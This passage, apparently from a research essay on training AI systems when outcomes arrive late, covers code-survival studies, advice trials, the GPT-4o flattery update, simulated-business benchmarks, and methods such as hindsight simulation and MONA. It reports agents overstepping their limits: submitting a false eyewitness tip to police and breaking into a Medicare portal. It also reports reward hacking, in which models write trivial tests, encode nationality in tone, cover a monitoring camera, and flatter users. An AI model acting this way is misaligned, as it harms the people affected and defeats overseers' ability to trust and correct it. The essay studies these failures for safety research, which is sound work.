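| Method | Devin's hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
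| Every merged change counts equally | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Every block of adjacent lines counts equally | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Every line, without Devin's largest change | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Every line, only changes followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| Every line, compared within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

One change of 36,537 lines explains much of this. It made up 42% of all the lines Devin wrote, and programmers later modified only 4.8% of it. It makes Devin's code look durable when every line counts equally, but has no more influence than a two-line fix when every merged change counts equally.

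The method of calculating uncertainty mattered even more. Lines in one project tend to change together, as when somebody rewrites a whole file, so a thousand such lines are much weaker evidence than a thousand lines from different projects. When Rahman and colleagues treated all lines as independent, 22 of the 44 Devin analyses showed that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code, 16 showed that they modified it later, and 6 showed no difference. After they accounted for lines changing together, 3 showed sooner modification, 1 showed later, and 40 showed no difference. Chance alone could have produced the four remaining differences.

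The finding of no difference is weak because only 31 projects had both Devin and human code. The comparison within projects could therefore reliably detect only differences of roughly threefold or more, and two successive checkpoints of an agent probably differ by much less. The result also came late. The newest lines of code dated from July 2025, and the reanalysis appeared in November 2026.

Some methods were inaccurate. One common technique checks whether the same text is at the same line number, so inserting a line can make the lines below it look modified. In a manual check, only 36% of the modifications it reported were real, compared with 99% for the best method. A developer who used the line-number technique to calculate rewards would often penalise the model for changes that never happened.

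The reanalysis also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis of repairs on its own data. The hazard ratio for corrective changes was 0.68 when repairs were identified with keyword rules and 1.37 when they were identified with language models. Neither figure was statistically significant. The language models agreed with human judgments much better than these keyword rules did, so 1.37 is more believable. But Xia and Miller had used a different classifier, which agreed closely with one author's labels on 100 commits. It therefore remains plausible, but not established, that agent code is repaired more often.

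### What a modified line means

Randomly assigning agents to projects would remove many of these problems, but the researcher would still have to decide whether a modified line counts as a bad result.

After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four commits that modified the code fixed a defect, for agents and people alike. The language models classed about half of these commits as adding functionality or adapting the code to new requirements. Code may therefore change often because customers like a feature and developers keep extending it.

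Other modifications provide little evidence either way. Nearly a fifth of programmers' changes to a line's text altered only the spacing. One commit restyled 128 lines that Devin had written, so that the code would pass a project's automatic style check. Its description began with "fix", and the keyword rules counted it as a repair.

An unmodified line is just as ambiguous. It may work well, or it may be unused. It may contain a flaw that nobody has found, as many lines of the Linux kernel did for years. Programmers may also leave bad code alone because they fear breaking something.

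Nobody touched the merged tables at the furniture shop for nine months, so the design was still unchanged just before the trouble began. When the owner asked for a second delivery address, the programmers could have rewritten the tables, which would have removed many of the agent's lines, or added yet another set of address columns, which would have kept those lines but made the design worse.

Survival is therefore another proxy, although it takes months to observe. Training on it would also invite new kinds of reward hacking. Rahman and colleagues found that lines in newly created files were about 43% less likely to change on any given day than lines in existing files, and lines in test files about 41% less likely than other lines. An agent rewarded for survival could learn to copy a function into a new file when it should have improved the shared one, which would make its lines last longer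 but leave the company with two copies to maintain.

Counting only repairs gets closer to what the company wants, but someone has to decide what each change was for. When two people classified the same 100 commits, their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Heavily used code also gets more bug reports, so an agent could look better just because few people run its code.

The cost of a repair also depends on who makes it. In Xia and Miller's data, agents made close to half of the bug fixes to lines that agents had written. If an agent can fix a fault in a few minutes, many repairs may cost a company less than one design that takes its engineers weeks to change.

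The shop's owner cares how much work the next feature takes. Version control records which lines changed, but not how long someone spent understanding them first. Borg and colleagues measured that time directly and needed 151 participants to compare code written with and without AI on one small application.

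## Advice and agent actions: what was found after the task ended

Version control records what happens to code after an agent has finished, but nothing similar records what people do with advice, so researchers have to ask them weeks or months later. Trials that do this and also measure something on the first day can show whether the early signal would have misled a developer.

### Personal advice

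*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents. Each participant talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships and received advice, while a control group talked about hobbies. Participants filled in questionnaires on mood and well-being before the conversation, immediately afterwards and two to three weeks later, when about 95% still took part.

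The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, the change in score was 0.09 points less favourable for people who had discussed a personal problem than for people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up a few weeks later, there was no measurable difference between the groups, and both were roughly back where they had started. A developer who looked only at the first day would have concluded that personal advice does slight harm compared with small talk.

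A different first-day comparison could have suggested a benefit. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that people who discussed a topic with a chatbot felt better immediately afterward than people who spent the same time writing a journal entry about it. Luettgau's follow-up suggests that such an improvement may not last a month.

At the follow-up, participants also reported whether they had acted on what the chatbot suggested:

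| Comparison | Share who followed the advice | Difference in well-being after 2–3 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against talk about hobbies | 75.6% against 59.5% | −0.02 (no clear difference) |
| Model given the participant's details against model without them | 77.7% against 73.6% | +0.05 |
| People who followed personal advice against people who did not | – | +0.11 |
| People who followed advice about hobbies against people who did not | – | +0.17 |

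In the last two rows, following the advice was associated at the case level with doing better afterwards. But moving the conversation from hobbies to personal problems raised the share who followed the advice by 16 percentage points without improving well-being, so following the advice lacked policy-level validity for that change. When the model received the participant's details, advice-following and well-being did change in the same direction, although people with personalised advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better later, whatever the advice is about.

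A five-hour training loop is too short to measure whether users act on advice, but a developer could ask them whether they intend to. In the trial, people's intentions predicted what they later reported doing. An exploratory analysis also found that the more GPT-4o flattered participants, the more likely they were to follow its advice. This link may not be causal, but it is a reason to worry that rewarding a model for users' intentions would teach it to flatter them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were less willing to adopt moral advice that came with bad justifications. Users therefore evaluate advice to some extent, although a model could also learn to justify the same advice more persuasively.

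The trial followed participants for two to three weeks, which is long enough to start exercising or have a difficult conversation, but not to find out whether a career change was wise. Participants reported their own behaviour, and some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The researchers also screened every message and replaced the harmful ones, which 22 of the 2,302 participants would otherwise have received. The share of participants whose depression or anxiety worsened markedly was about 6–8% in every condition, so the averages don't seem to obscure a group that the advice harmed.

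### Tutoring

In education, a higher early signal can come with a lower later result. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey, describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with 839 Turkish high-school students. Some practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version instructed to withhold direct answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without help.

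Students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice and 17% worse on the exam than students without AI, according to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). The survey reports an exam loss of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 42nd percentile. A developer who rewarded practice scores would have chosen ordinary GPT-4 over no AI, even though students learned less with it.

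With the safeguards, students scored only 0.01 standard deviations lower on the exam than students without AI. The instructions prevented the loss but did not produce a gain, so any improvement in practice scores would still have overstated what the students learned.

Practice scores failed as a stand-in for exam results here because AI could supply the answers. When a student works alone, a correct answer is evidence that they can solve the problem, but a student using ordinary GPT-4 may only have copied it. This violates the Prentice condition, since students with the same practice score have different exam prospects depending on the tutor.

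A developer could have avoided this mistake without waiting a year. The exam came after the practice period, so a short test without AI at the end of each lesson would probably have revealed the problem. The test score could also serve as a fairly quick reward, though it wouldn't show whether better results on the test lead to better results at the end of the year.

Withholding answers is not a reliable general remedy either. In another trial in the survey, unrestricted AI tutoring raised scores on an unaided exam by 0.34 standard deviations, while restricted access raised them by 0.13, an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A developer who restricted the tutor because of the Turkish trial might have lowered students' scores in this one.

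*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also reports three experiments by Liu and others in which AI help improved people's maths and reading performance but reduced their persistence and their performance on later tasks without it. The paper's own data, from millions of interactions on a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, show that students spent less time on maths problems and learned less from them. Nobody randomly assigned those students to use AI, so the causal claim depends on comparing problems that AI could easily solve with problems it could not, and supervised work with unsupervised work.

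*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports immediate successes for LearnLM, an AI tutor, in UK schools that use the maths platform Eedi. To measure longer-term effects, it recommends that future trials give each student one kind of support throughout, follow the students for several months and test them with external exams. If students switch between human and AI help, researchers cannot credit a good exam result to either.

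### Advice to small businesses

Researchers can measure the results of business advice in money, without asking anyone how they feel. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, randomly assigned 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs to get an AI business adviser or not. The adviser was a version of GPT-4 available through WhatsApp. The researchers tracked revenues and profits over the five-month experiment.

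Otis and colleagues could not rule out an average effect of zero. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15% from the assistant, but those whose businesses were doing badly did about 8% worse. The researchers found that the two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they attribute the results to the owners' judgment.

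A rating of the advice itself could not have predicted this. The two groups' messages were alike, so an expert grading them on the day would have given both groups about the same score. That score would not have shown the loss for the owners who could least afford one.

Rewarding the adviser for profits after five months would not by itself solve the problem. Suppose a suggestion to advertise more raises profits for owners with spare stock and lowers them for owners who are short of cash. If the model has no information about which kind of owner it is advising, the rewards will average out and provide little signal about when to make the suggestion. The model would also have to learn to ask about stock and cash first, and it can learn this from the late outcome only if the record includes enough about each business to explain why the results differed.

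### Health and savings

Early signals can also be too pessimistic. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI well-being tool for students at several institutions. Resilience rose over time among students who had the tool and stayed steady among the others. Loneliness and sense of belonging also changed more favourably in the group with the tool. These two effects were tiny, with standardised coefficients of 0.03 and 0.04, but they depended on time, so a developer who judged the tool on the first day would have underestimated it. The participants were students using a preventive tool, so the results are weak evidence about medical advice to sick people.

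Developers and researchers can't wait to see how advice on retirement savings turns out. Blumberg (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that AI models generally encourage sound habits, such as spending less, saving more for retirement and investing more in shares, but that their recommendations lead to less wealth when the prompts are written by women or by people who know less about finance. Nobody has spent a working life following a language model's advice, so any figure for the resulting wealth is a projection that depends on assumptions about wages, markets and whether people keep following the advice. Researchers can use such a projection to show that two groups get different recommendations, but not to establish how their retirements will turn out.

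### The GPT-4o update

These trials compare versions of an AI tool but don't train it on the early signal. OpenAI did train on an early signal, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in the April 2025 update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users.

The ratings had some value, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update as a whole weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

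Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, had experienced staff talk to it, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. None of these checks specifically tracked flattery, and the company put more weight on the favourable A/B results than on the doubts of the staff who had talked to the model.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that training had just begun to reward. A model trained to earn better ratings will tend to earn them in a test, whether or not it gives better advice. The other measures, including side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, also depended on what users liked at the time.

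OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It monitored early use and user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

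OpenAI could act within days because users could see the fault in the replies. Someone who described a foolish plan and got enthusiastic praise could recognise the problem at once and complain. The company had relied on misleading ratings, but other evidence was available almost as quickly.

Now suppose an update had instead made GPT-4o slightly more willing to support people who were thinking of leaving their jobs. Each reply might seem balanced and reasonable, and users would rate the replies well, since many would be hoping for encouragement. In Luettgau's trial, about 65% of participants who discussed their careers followed the chatbot's advice. Some users would therefore probably resign, and their savings might run out six months later.

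By then the evidence would be hard to interpret. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks, so after six months two more versions would probably have replaced the faulty one. The update also reached everyone within two days, leaving no group on the old version for comparison. If more users were out of work in October, the cause could be the chatbot, the economy or the time of year. Someone who regretted resigning might not connect the decision to a conversation in April, or might blame the employer.

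After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would be prepared to block a release over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. Those measures work best against faults that somebody has already identified. In its first account of the episode, OpenAI also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but long-term satisfaction can mislead too. Stanford (2026) describes experiments in which agreeable AI advice left people less empathetic and more convinced that they were right in a personal dispute, yet they still preferred it. Someone who loses a friend after such advice and goes on blaming the friend may be satisfied with the chatbot for years.

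### Two agent actions in the summer of 2026

Agents act on computer systems, where their actions leave records. When an agent submits a form or reads a file, the effect can be immediate, so nearly all of the outcome delay may be the time it takes to notice the effect and trace it to the model.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, where the model submitted a false tip, written as if by an eyewitness, about a real killing. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), the company told the police on 7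 October.

The police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that officers then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which mentions a sensitive form that Claude should not have submitted and says that the cases it describes had minimal real-world impact.

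The second case was more serious. An internal OpenAI agent, working on a request to research medical spending, broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released to parliament:

- On 19 June, Australian time, the agent retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal.
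- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally, after a review of past training and evaluation runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public. Its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.
- On 11 September, staff found the email during a daily check of the inbox.
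- On 15 September, they confirmed that the weakness in the portal was real.

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI explained its own delay by saying that it wanted to finish its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account. It now thinks it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. On 28 September the company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

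### An older incident that the first search missed

The delays were longer in Anthropic's security tests. Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems in three incidents between April and July 2026, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 records of past tests.

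That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records to share with METR, and published it on 9 September. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so customers had been using it for about six months before the company learned what the early version had done. If Anthropic had found it within a week or two, the company could have considered the incident before the release.

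The table shows both the time until the developer found each incident and the time until it told the people affected. For the January case, the last column gives the time until publication, by which point Anthropic had notified the people affected.

| Incident | From the act to discovery | From discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
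| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | About 6 to 8 months | About 1 to 6 weeks |

Only the middle column matters for training, because a developer can use an incident as soon as it knows about it. With a five-hour loop, 72 days is about 346 cycles and 54 days is about 259. The last column matters to the people affected, since OpenAI knew of the breach for four weeks while Services Australia, unaware of the weakness, could not start repairing it.

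Companies may have missed other incidents that are harder to recognise. Like the ages of discovered Linux flaws, the delays are therefore not a fair sample. The known incidents all happened during the developers' own tests or internal work, and the developers had detailed records. A small company that uses an agent to write to its suppliers may keep far fewer records.

### Searching the logs sooner

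In each case, the developer had a record of the action long before anybody read it. The police and Services Australia did not discover the incidents on their own, and the false tip looked like any other spam. The developer's records identified the model, so once somebody found the right entry, it took little time to establish which model was responsible.

After finding the January incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. OpenAI's review covered "billions" of runs. No team of people could read that many records, but software can check each one as it is written.

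Anthropic has started to catch some actions while the task is still running. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In those cases, the time until someone notices could fall from months to minutes, which is shorter than Cursor's training cycle.

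Such a classifier detects only what its designers thought to look for. In the Philadelphia test, Claude was supposed to be using live web pages, so internet access alone would not have been suspicious. To catch the tip, a monitor would have had to detect that the form was meant for real witnesses and that Claude was not a witness. That is harder than detecting internet access, but all the information needed was available on 18 July.

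Some agent actions have consequences that take longer to appear. If the police had believed the tip, detectives might have spent months pursuing the wrong person. A faster search of the logs could have prevented that harm by letting Anthropic warn the police before anyone acted on the tip, even though the search could not have measured the harm on the first day.

Advice offers fewer such opportunities. Both the nurse whom a chatbot advised to become a lawyer and the chatbot's developer have a complete record of the conversation. An expert who reads it the same evening may find a factual error or notice that the chatbot didn't ask about money. But neither the expert nor a better monitoring system can find out whether she will like practising law, because she hasn't done it yet.

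## Ways to bring later outcomes into a fast loop

A developer who can't wait to see how the nurse's legal career turns out could simulate it or ask an expert how it is likely to go. The developer could also reward the chatbot based on a guess, then correct the reward as more information arrives. For a shop or a software product, a simulation could cover months of business in an afternoon. Premise 3 is false if any of these methods gets the later outcome, or an accurate substitute for it, into the training loop in time.

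### Simulating the outcome before the rating

In the simulated marketplace, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to make false claims about products. Liang and colleagues explain this by what such a rating measures. A shopper who rates the service before using the product has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that prediction. They define two values:

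foresight value = expected utility, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight value = expected utility, given what a world model predicts

Utility here is the discounted sum of what the user gains from acting after the conversation. A world model is a program, here a language model, that predicts what happens next. The developer can leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt, so that what the chatbot says can affect the simulated outcome only through what the user decides to do. A shopper may still buy a television because of a false claim that it has 8K resolution, but will find out that it doesn't before rating the service.

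Training with simulated hindsight has four steps:

1. The chatbot advises a simulated user, who makes a decision.
2. The world model simulates what follows from that decision.
3. The user sees the result and compares the service with that of another conversation.
4. Training makes the preferred kind of advice more likely.

Liang and colleagues tried this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. The restaurant and course settings had the same structure as the marketplace, and every option had a price and eight features. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and a 70-billion-weight Llama model simulated both the user and the world.

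In the shopping task, training one of the small models on immediate ratings brought its average rating to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. Training with simulated hindsight led to a lower rating of 0.41 but a higher utility of +0.18. The other two settings showed the same pattern. The benefit also seemed to extend to tests for made-up facts, where a model's average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after training with hindsight but was 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

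They then had 200 people use the shopping chatbots:

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to return the product | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one was much worse for its users. This is good evidence that simulated outcomes can improve advice to real people. But the "later" outcome was only whether a product met a requirement that the researchers had assigned, which anyone could look up in the table of features.

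The world model's predictions are also a proxy and can be wrong. Liang and colleagues reply that its errors do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the predictions. This is right about persuasion, but training can also exploit an error by influencing what the user chooses. Suppose the world model assumes that every television lasts ten years, but one cheap brand usually fails after two. A chatbot that recommends this brand earns high hindsight ratings without saying anything false, and each update makes the recommendation more common.

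In one test, the small chatbot's own underlying model simulated the outcomes less accurately than the large model did, but utility still reached +0.12. This suggests that random simulator mistakes are tolerable when the prediction is easy. It is little evidence about simulating a database over nine months, where all available models might overlook the same problem.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most

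γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) ÷ (1 − γ)

Suppose a database is worth between 0 and 1 to the shop each month, and γ is 0.9 per month, so the total is at most 10. Stopping at N = 3 could then distort the comparison by up to 6.6, and stopping at N = 24 by up to 0.7. This bound assumes that the simulated months are correct. For the nurse's career, that would require correctly predicting years of her working life.

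### Running a business or a codebase at high speed

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model operates a simulated vending machine. Each sub-task is simple, but performance often gets worse over a long run. The benchmark has become the template for a family of simulations in which an agent runs a business, and later versions cover larger businesses and longer periods. Researchers mostly use these simulations to test models, but a developer could also train on one, because the final profit is available as soon as the run ends.

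In *StoreBench*, Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026) trained an agent to run a fictional online clothes shop built on real commerce software. Customers place orders, suppliers fail and returns come in days after a sale. The calendar advances only as the agent uses up its allowance of operations, so a slow model faces the same simulated month as a fast one. Growth in the shop's net assets makes up 70% of the score, and reliable service and regular attendance make up the rest.

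The researchers trained a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on five tasks of 7 to 15 simulated days. At first, nearly every attempt lost money and scored zero for business results, so the scores didn't show which attempts at a task were better. The researchers then changed the training reward to rank the losing shops against each other. After 36 updates and 1,080 attempts, the average score on eleven other tasks, lasting 30 to 45 simulated days, rose from 0.136 to 0.373. The share of runs that ended in profit rose from 3% to 72%.

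The model improved mostly at routine work. It shipped 89% of orders on time, up from 65%, and handled 45% of returns, up from 16%. It rarely changed prices or restocked, and only 3 of its 99 runs reached the pass mark. Pricing and restocking decisions take the longest to show their effects, so this single training run does not yet show that training in simulated time teaches a model to make them well.

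A simulated world can have loopholes that a real one lacks. Raghuvanshi and colleagues searched the code and 756 earlier runs for exploits, closed each one they found, and wrote a scripted policy that tries all of them. That policy now scores 0.04 on average, compared with 0.46 to 0.76 for honest trading policies. The test covers only exploits already found, so others may remain.

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) points out a loophole in *Vending-Bench*: a language model plays the supplier and may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. *CEO-Bench* instead simulates a software start-up over 500 days, using explicit rules for almost everything. Persuasive language doesn't affect these rules, but people had to choose the numbers in them. For example, when the agent improves its product, a competitor raises customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the improvement. Removing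 the competitor made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a strategy that works in the simulation may depend on a false assumption about competitors.

Real data can replace some of these assumptions. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) based customer demand at 20 simulated vending machines on six months of sales records. Total simulated sales for eight later weeks were within 0.7% of real sales. The error for a single machine in a single week was much larger, about 47%, but carrying forward the previous four weeks' sales gave an error of 56%.

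That comparison used the simulation's standard prices. The designers chose how strongly customers react to price changes and the weather, and these reactions "remain unvalidated by design". An agent trained to maximise profit would soon try prices far from the usual ones, where the least evidence supports the simulator. GPT-6.1 Sol made the most money of the five models tested but, by the simulator's measure, set by far the worst prices. Without data on how real customers respond, nobody can tell how much this poor pricing matters outside the simulation.

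With codebases, later outcomes are easier to observe quickly, because real projects have records of what their developers changed next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, took 100 sequences of three successive changes from 50 Python projects. They had an agent make the three changes in order, each in a fresh session. The agent also attempted the later changes starting from the human developers' code. The difference in success measures how much harder the later changes are when the agent builds on its own earlier work.

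Over 1,996 comparisons, agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own code than when they built on human code. The gap was 14.0 points if success also required every earlier test to pass. The disadvantage was concentrated in the about two-thirds of starting points where the agent's earlier changes had left tests failing. When their own code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the next task, agents did at least about as well as they did from human code (2.7 points better, with a 95% interval from 0.5 worse to 6.1 better).

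For these changes, a good test suite caught nearly all of the later problems that the experiment could detect. This supports using an early signal, but the typical human change was only 17 lines long. A redesign like the shop's could pass every test and still make the tenth later change very difficult. *SlopCodeBench* cites work by Deng and colleagues in which agents built on their own code through 98 milestones and the pass rate fell from 80% to 38%.

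The later maintenance was also done by agents, which may struggle with different things from people. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) likewise found, across four benchmarks and four models, that building on agent code lowers later success more often than building on human code. The clearest sign of trouble in the code was a subtle change in its behavior. The study did not use human maintainers because recruiting them for every task was infeasible, so neither experiment measures the programmers' time that the shop's owner pays for.

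A simulation can skip a wait without losing accuracy when nothing relevant happens during it. Most of the nine months in the shop example were spent waiting for the owner's next idea, so a replay could have included the request for a second delivery address an hour after the redesign. The developer would only need to supply that request, perhaps from another shop's history. When the outcome is a drug's effect on the heart, the body changes throughout the wait, so a developer who wants to skip those years needs a model of the changes that has been checked against real patients.

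### Revising the reward as results arrive

A developer can reward the model immediately, based on a best guess about the outcome, and then revise the reward as results come in, so training doesn't have to pause. AI safety researchers were discussing this approach by 2022. Developers who want their models to plan far ahead have a reason to keep revising the reward for as long as they can.

Suppose the shop's redesign first earns a high reward, and nine months later the developer marks it down. The first update moved the weights by an amount proportional to Ψ_guess × ∇ log π(y|x). The revision calls for a further change:

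correction ∝ (Ψ_revised − Ψ_guess) × ∇ log π(y|x)

If the outcome were known immediately, this correction would turn the original update into the right one. After nine months, however, a five-hour loop has completed 1,314 more cycles, and the developer has to apply the correction to a model that has since changed.

The correction is useful if the current model still merges tables, since it makes merging less likely. If the model has already stopped merging them, there is little left to correct. If it now uses a design that no earlier version produced, the old result may not apply to that design. The correction also cannot undo the mistaken reward's earlier effects. Every later version learned from attempts by a model that this reward had helped to shape, and companies are already using the databases it built in the meantime.

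The developer could go back to an old checkpoint and train again with the revised rewards. This is practical if the run is as fast as R1-Zero's, which took eight days. But the restarted model will soon produce new designs, and their late outcomes will have to be guessed too. A revision therefore helps most if it improves the grader that makes those guesses. The grader then becomes a learned predictor of late outcomes, and its predictions need their own checks.

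Beale's figures on later repairs to Linux kernel fixes show that most revisions to a developer's estimate would be tiny and a few would be large. A developer who knew only the averages would start by expecting 0.084 repairs per fix over three years. About half of all repairs come within 90 days, so after 90 days without one, the estimate would fall to 0.043. After one repair, it would rise to about 1.04, if early repairs don't change the chance of later ones. The few large revisions would carry much of the information, but they would also do the most harm if somebody had blamed the wrong change.

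If people keep revising a model's rewards for months, the model may also learn to pursue results that are months away. Training it on faults that were detected late can teach it to hide its faults.

### Approving a step for its expected effects

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take the opposite approach, in which training ignores what happens after each step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Instead of the sum of current and future rewards, MONA maximises only

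reward for this step + approval for this step

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a panel of experts, but must not base the approval on what the action led to. The algorithm therefore optimizes only for the current step, and any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's judgment.

The purpose is to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, including hacks that the overseer would fail to notice. MONA was not designed for slow outcomes, but it suits a fast loop because the approval is available straight away. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small experiments:

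- A Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. In a podcast interview with Filan, in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, who worked on MONA, gives the example of a test that expects zero for an empty list, followed by code that always returns zero. MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on independent tests.
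- A Gemini model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA it did not, and it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
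- An agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the task after the first block. Ordinary training found that one block could cover the camera while the agent pushed in both. MONA's agent pushed in one block, as intended.

When the researchers added random noise to the overseer's foresight in the grid world, the agent could still do well without cheating, although the agent had to look more steps ahead as the noise increased. But an overseer's errors about late outcomes are unlikely to be random. The reviewer who accepted the merged tables was in effect relying on foresight, and a hundred others who thought only about the slow sales report might have accepted them too.

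Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing the approval on an outcome. In the loan task, a fixed copy of a decision model read each summary and made the decision, and the result of that decision became the approval. The summarising model again learned to signal nationality through tone. Hindsight simulation could have the same problem, because a model can learn to influence whatever produces the simulated outcome. But hindsight simulation was designed for cases like flattery, which MONA does not address because flattery needs only one step. Farquhar and colleagues would leave single-step problems to other methods of oversight.

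Foresight can also lead an overseer to approve steps towards bad outcomes. Filan raises an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves it because they imagine the finished book selling well. If the overseer doesn't realise that the book would sell because it is effective propaganda, their approval rewards the first step towards propaganda. Lindner accepts that this could happen, but thinks training is much less likely to find such a plan when the overseer has to approve of each step on its own merits.

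A model trained with MONA cannot learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Filan thinks the loss may be smaller than this example suggests, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He proposes training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur to find out how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner expects a useful gain, because he finds it much easier to judge a research proposal than to think of one. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, because developers can still mostly detect and fix reward hacking in them.

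### What each method needs to know about the future

| Method | Needed when the model acts | Needed later |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | A prediction of what the user will do and what will follow | Nothing |
| Simulated business or codebase | Rules for how the world responds, or a record of what people asked for next | Nothing |
| Revised reward | A rough guess | The real outcome, while the model still behaves in a similar way |
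| MONA | An overseer who can tell which steps tend to end well | Nothing |

Only revision uses the real outcome of what the model did, and its first update still relies on a guess. Premise 3 therefore holds for that first update, although the early signal can be far better than a user's thanks or a passing test. However, Farquhar and colleagues expect that the more an approval depends on outcomes, real or simulated, the higher the measured reward and the greater the risk that the model finds strategies nobody understands.

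Any of these four methods could have steered the agent away from merging the shop's tables, but only if someone had already seen merged tables cause trouble and put that knowledge into the world model, the list of change requests, the first guess or the overseer's judgment. If the mistake had been new to everyone, only a revised reward could have reflected it, and only nine months later.

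## How a proxy can be checked against what happened later

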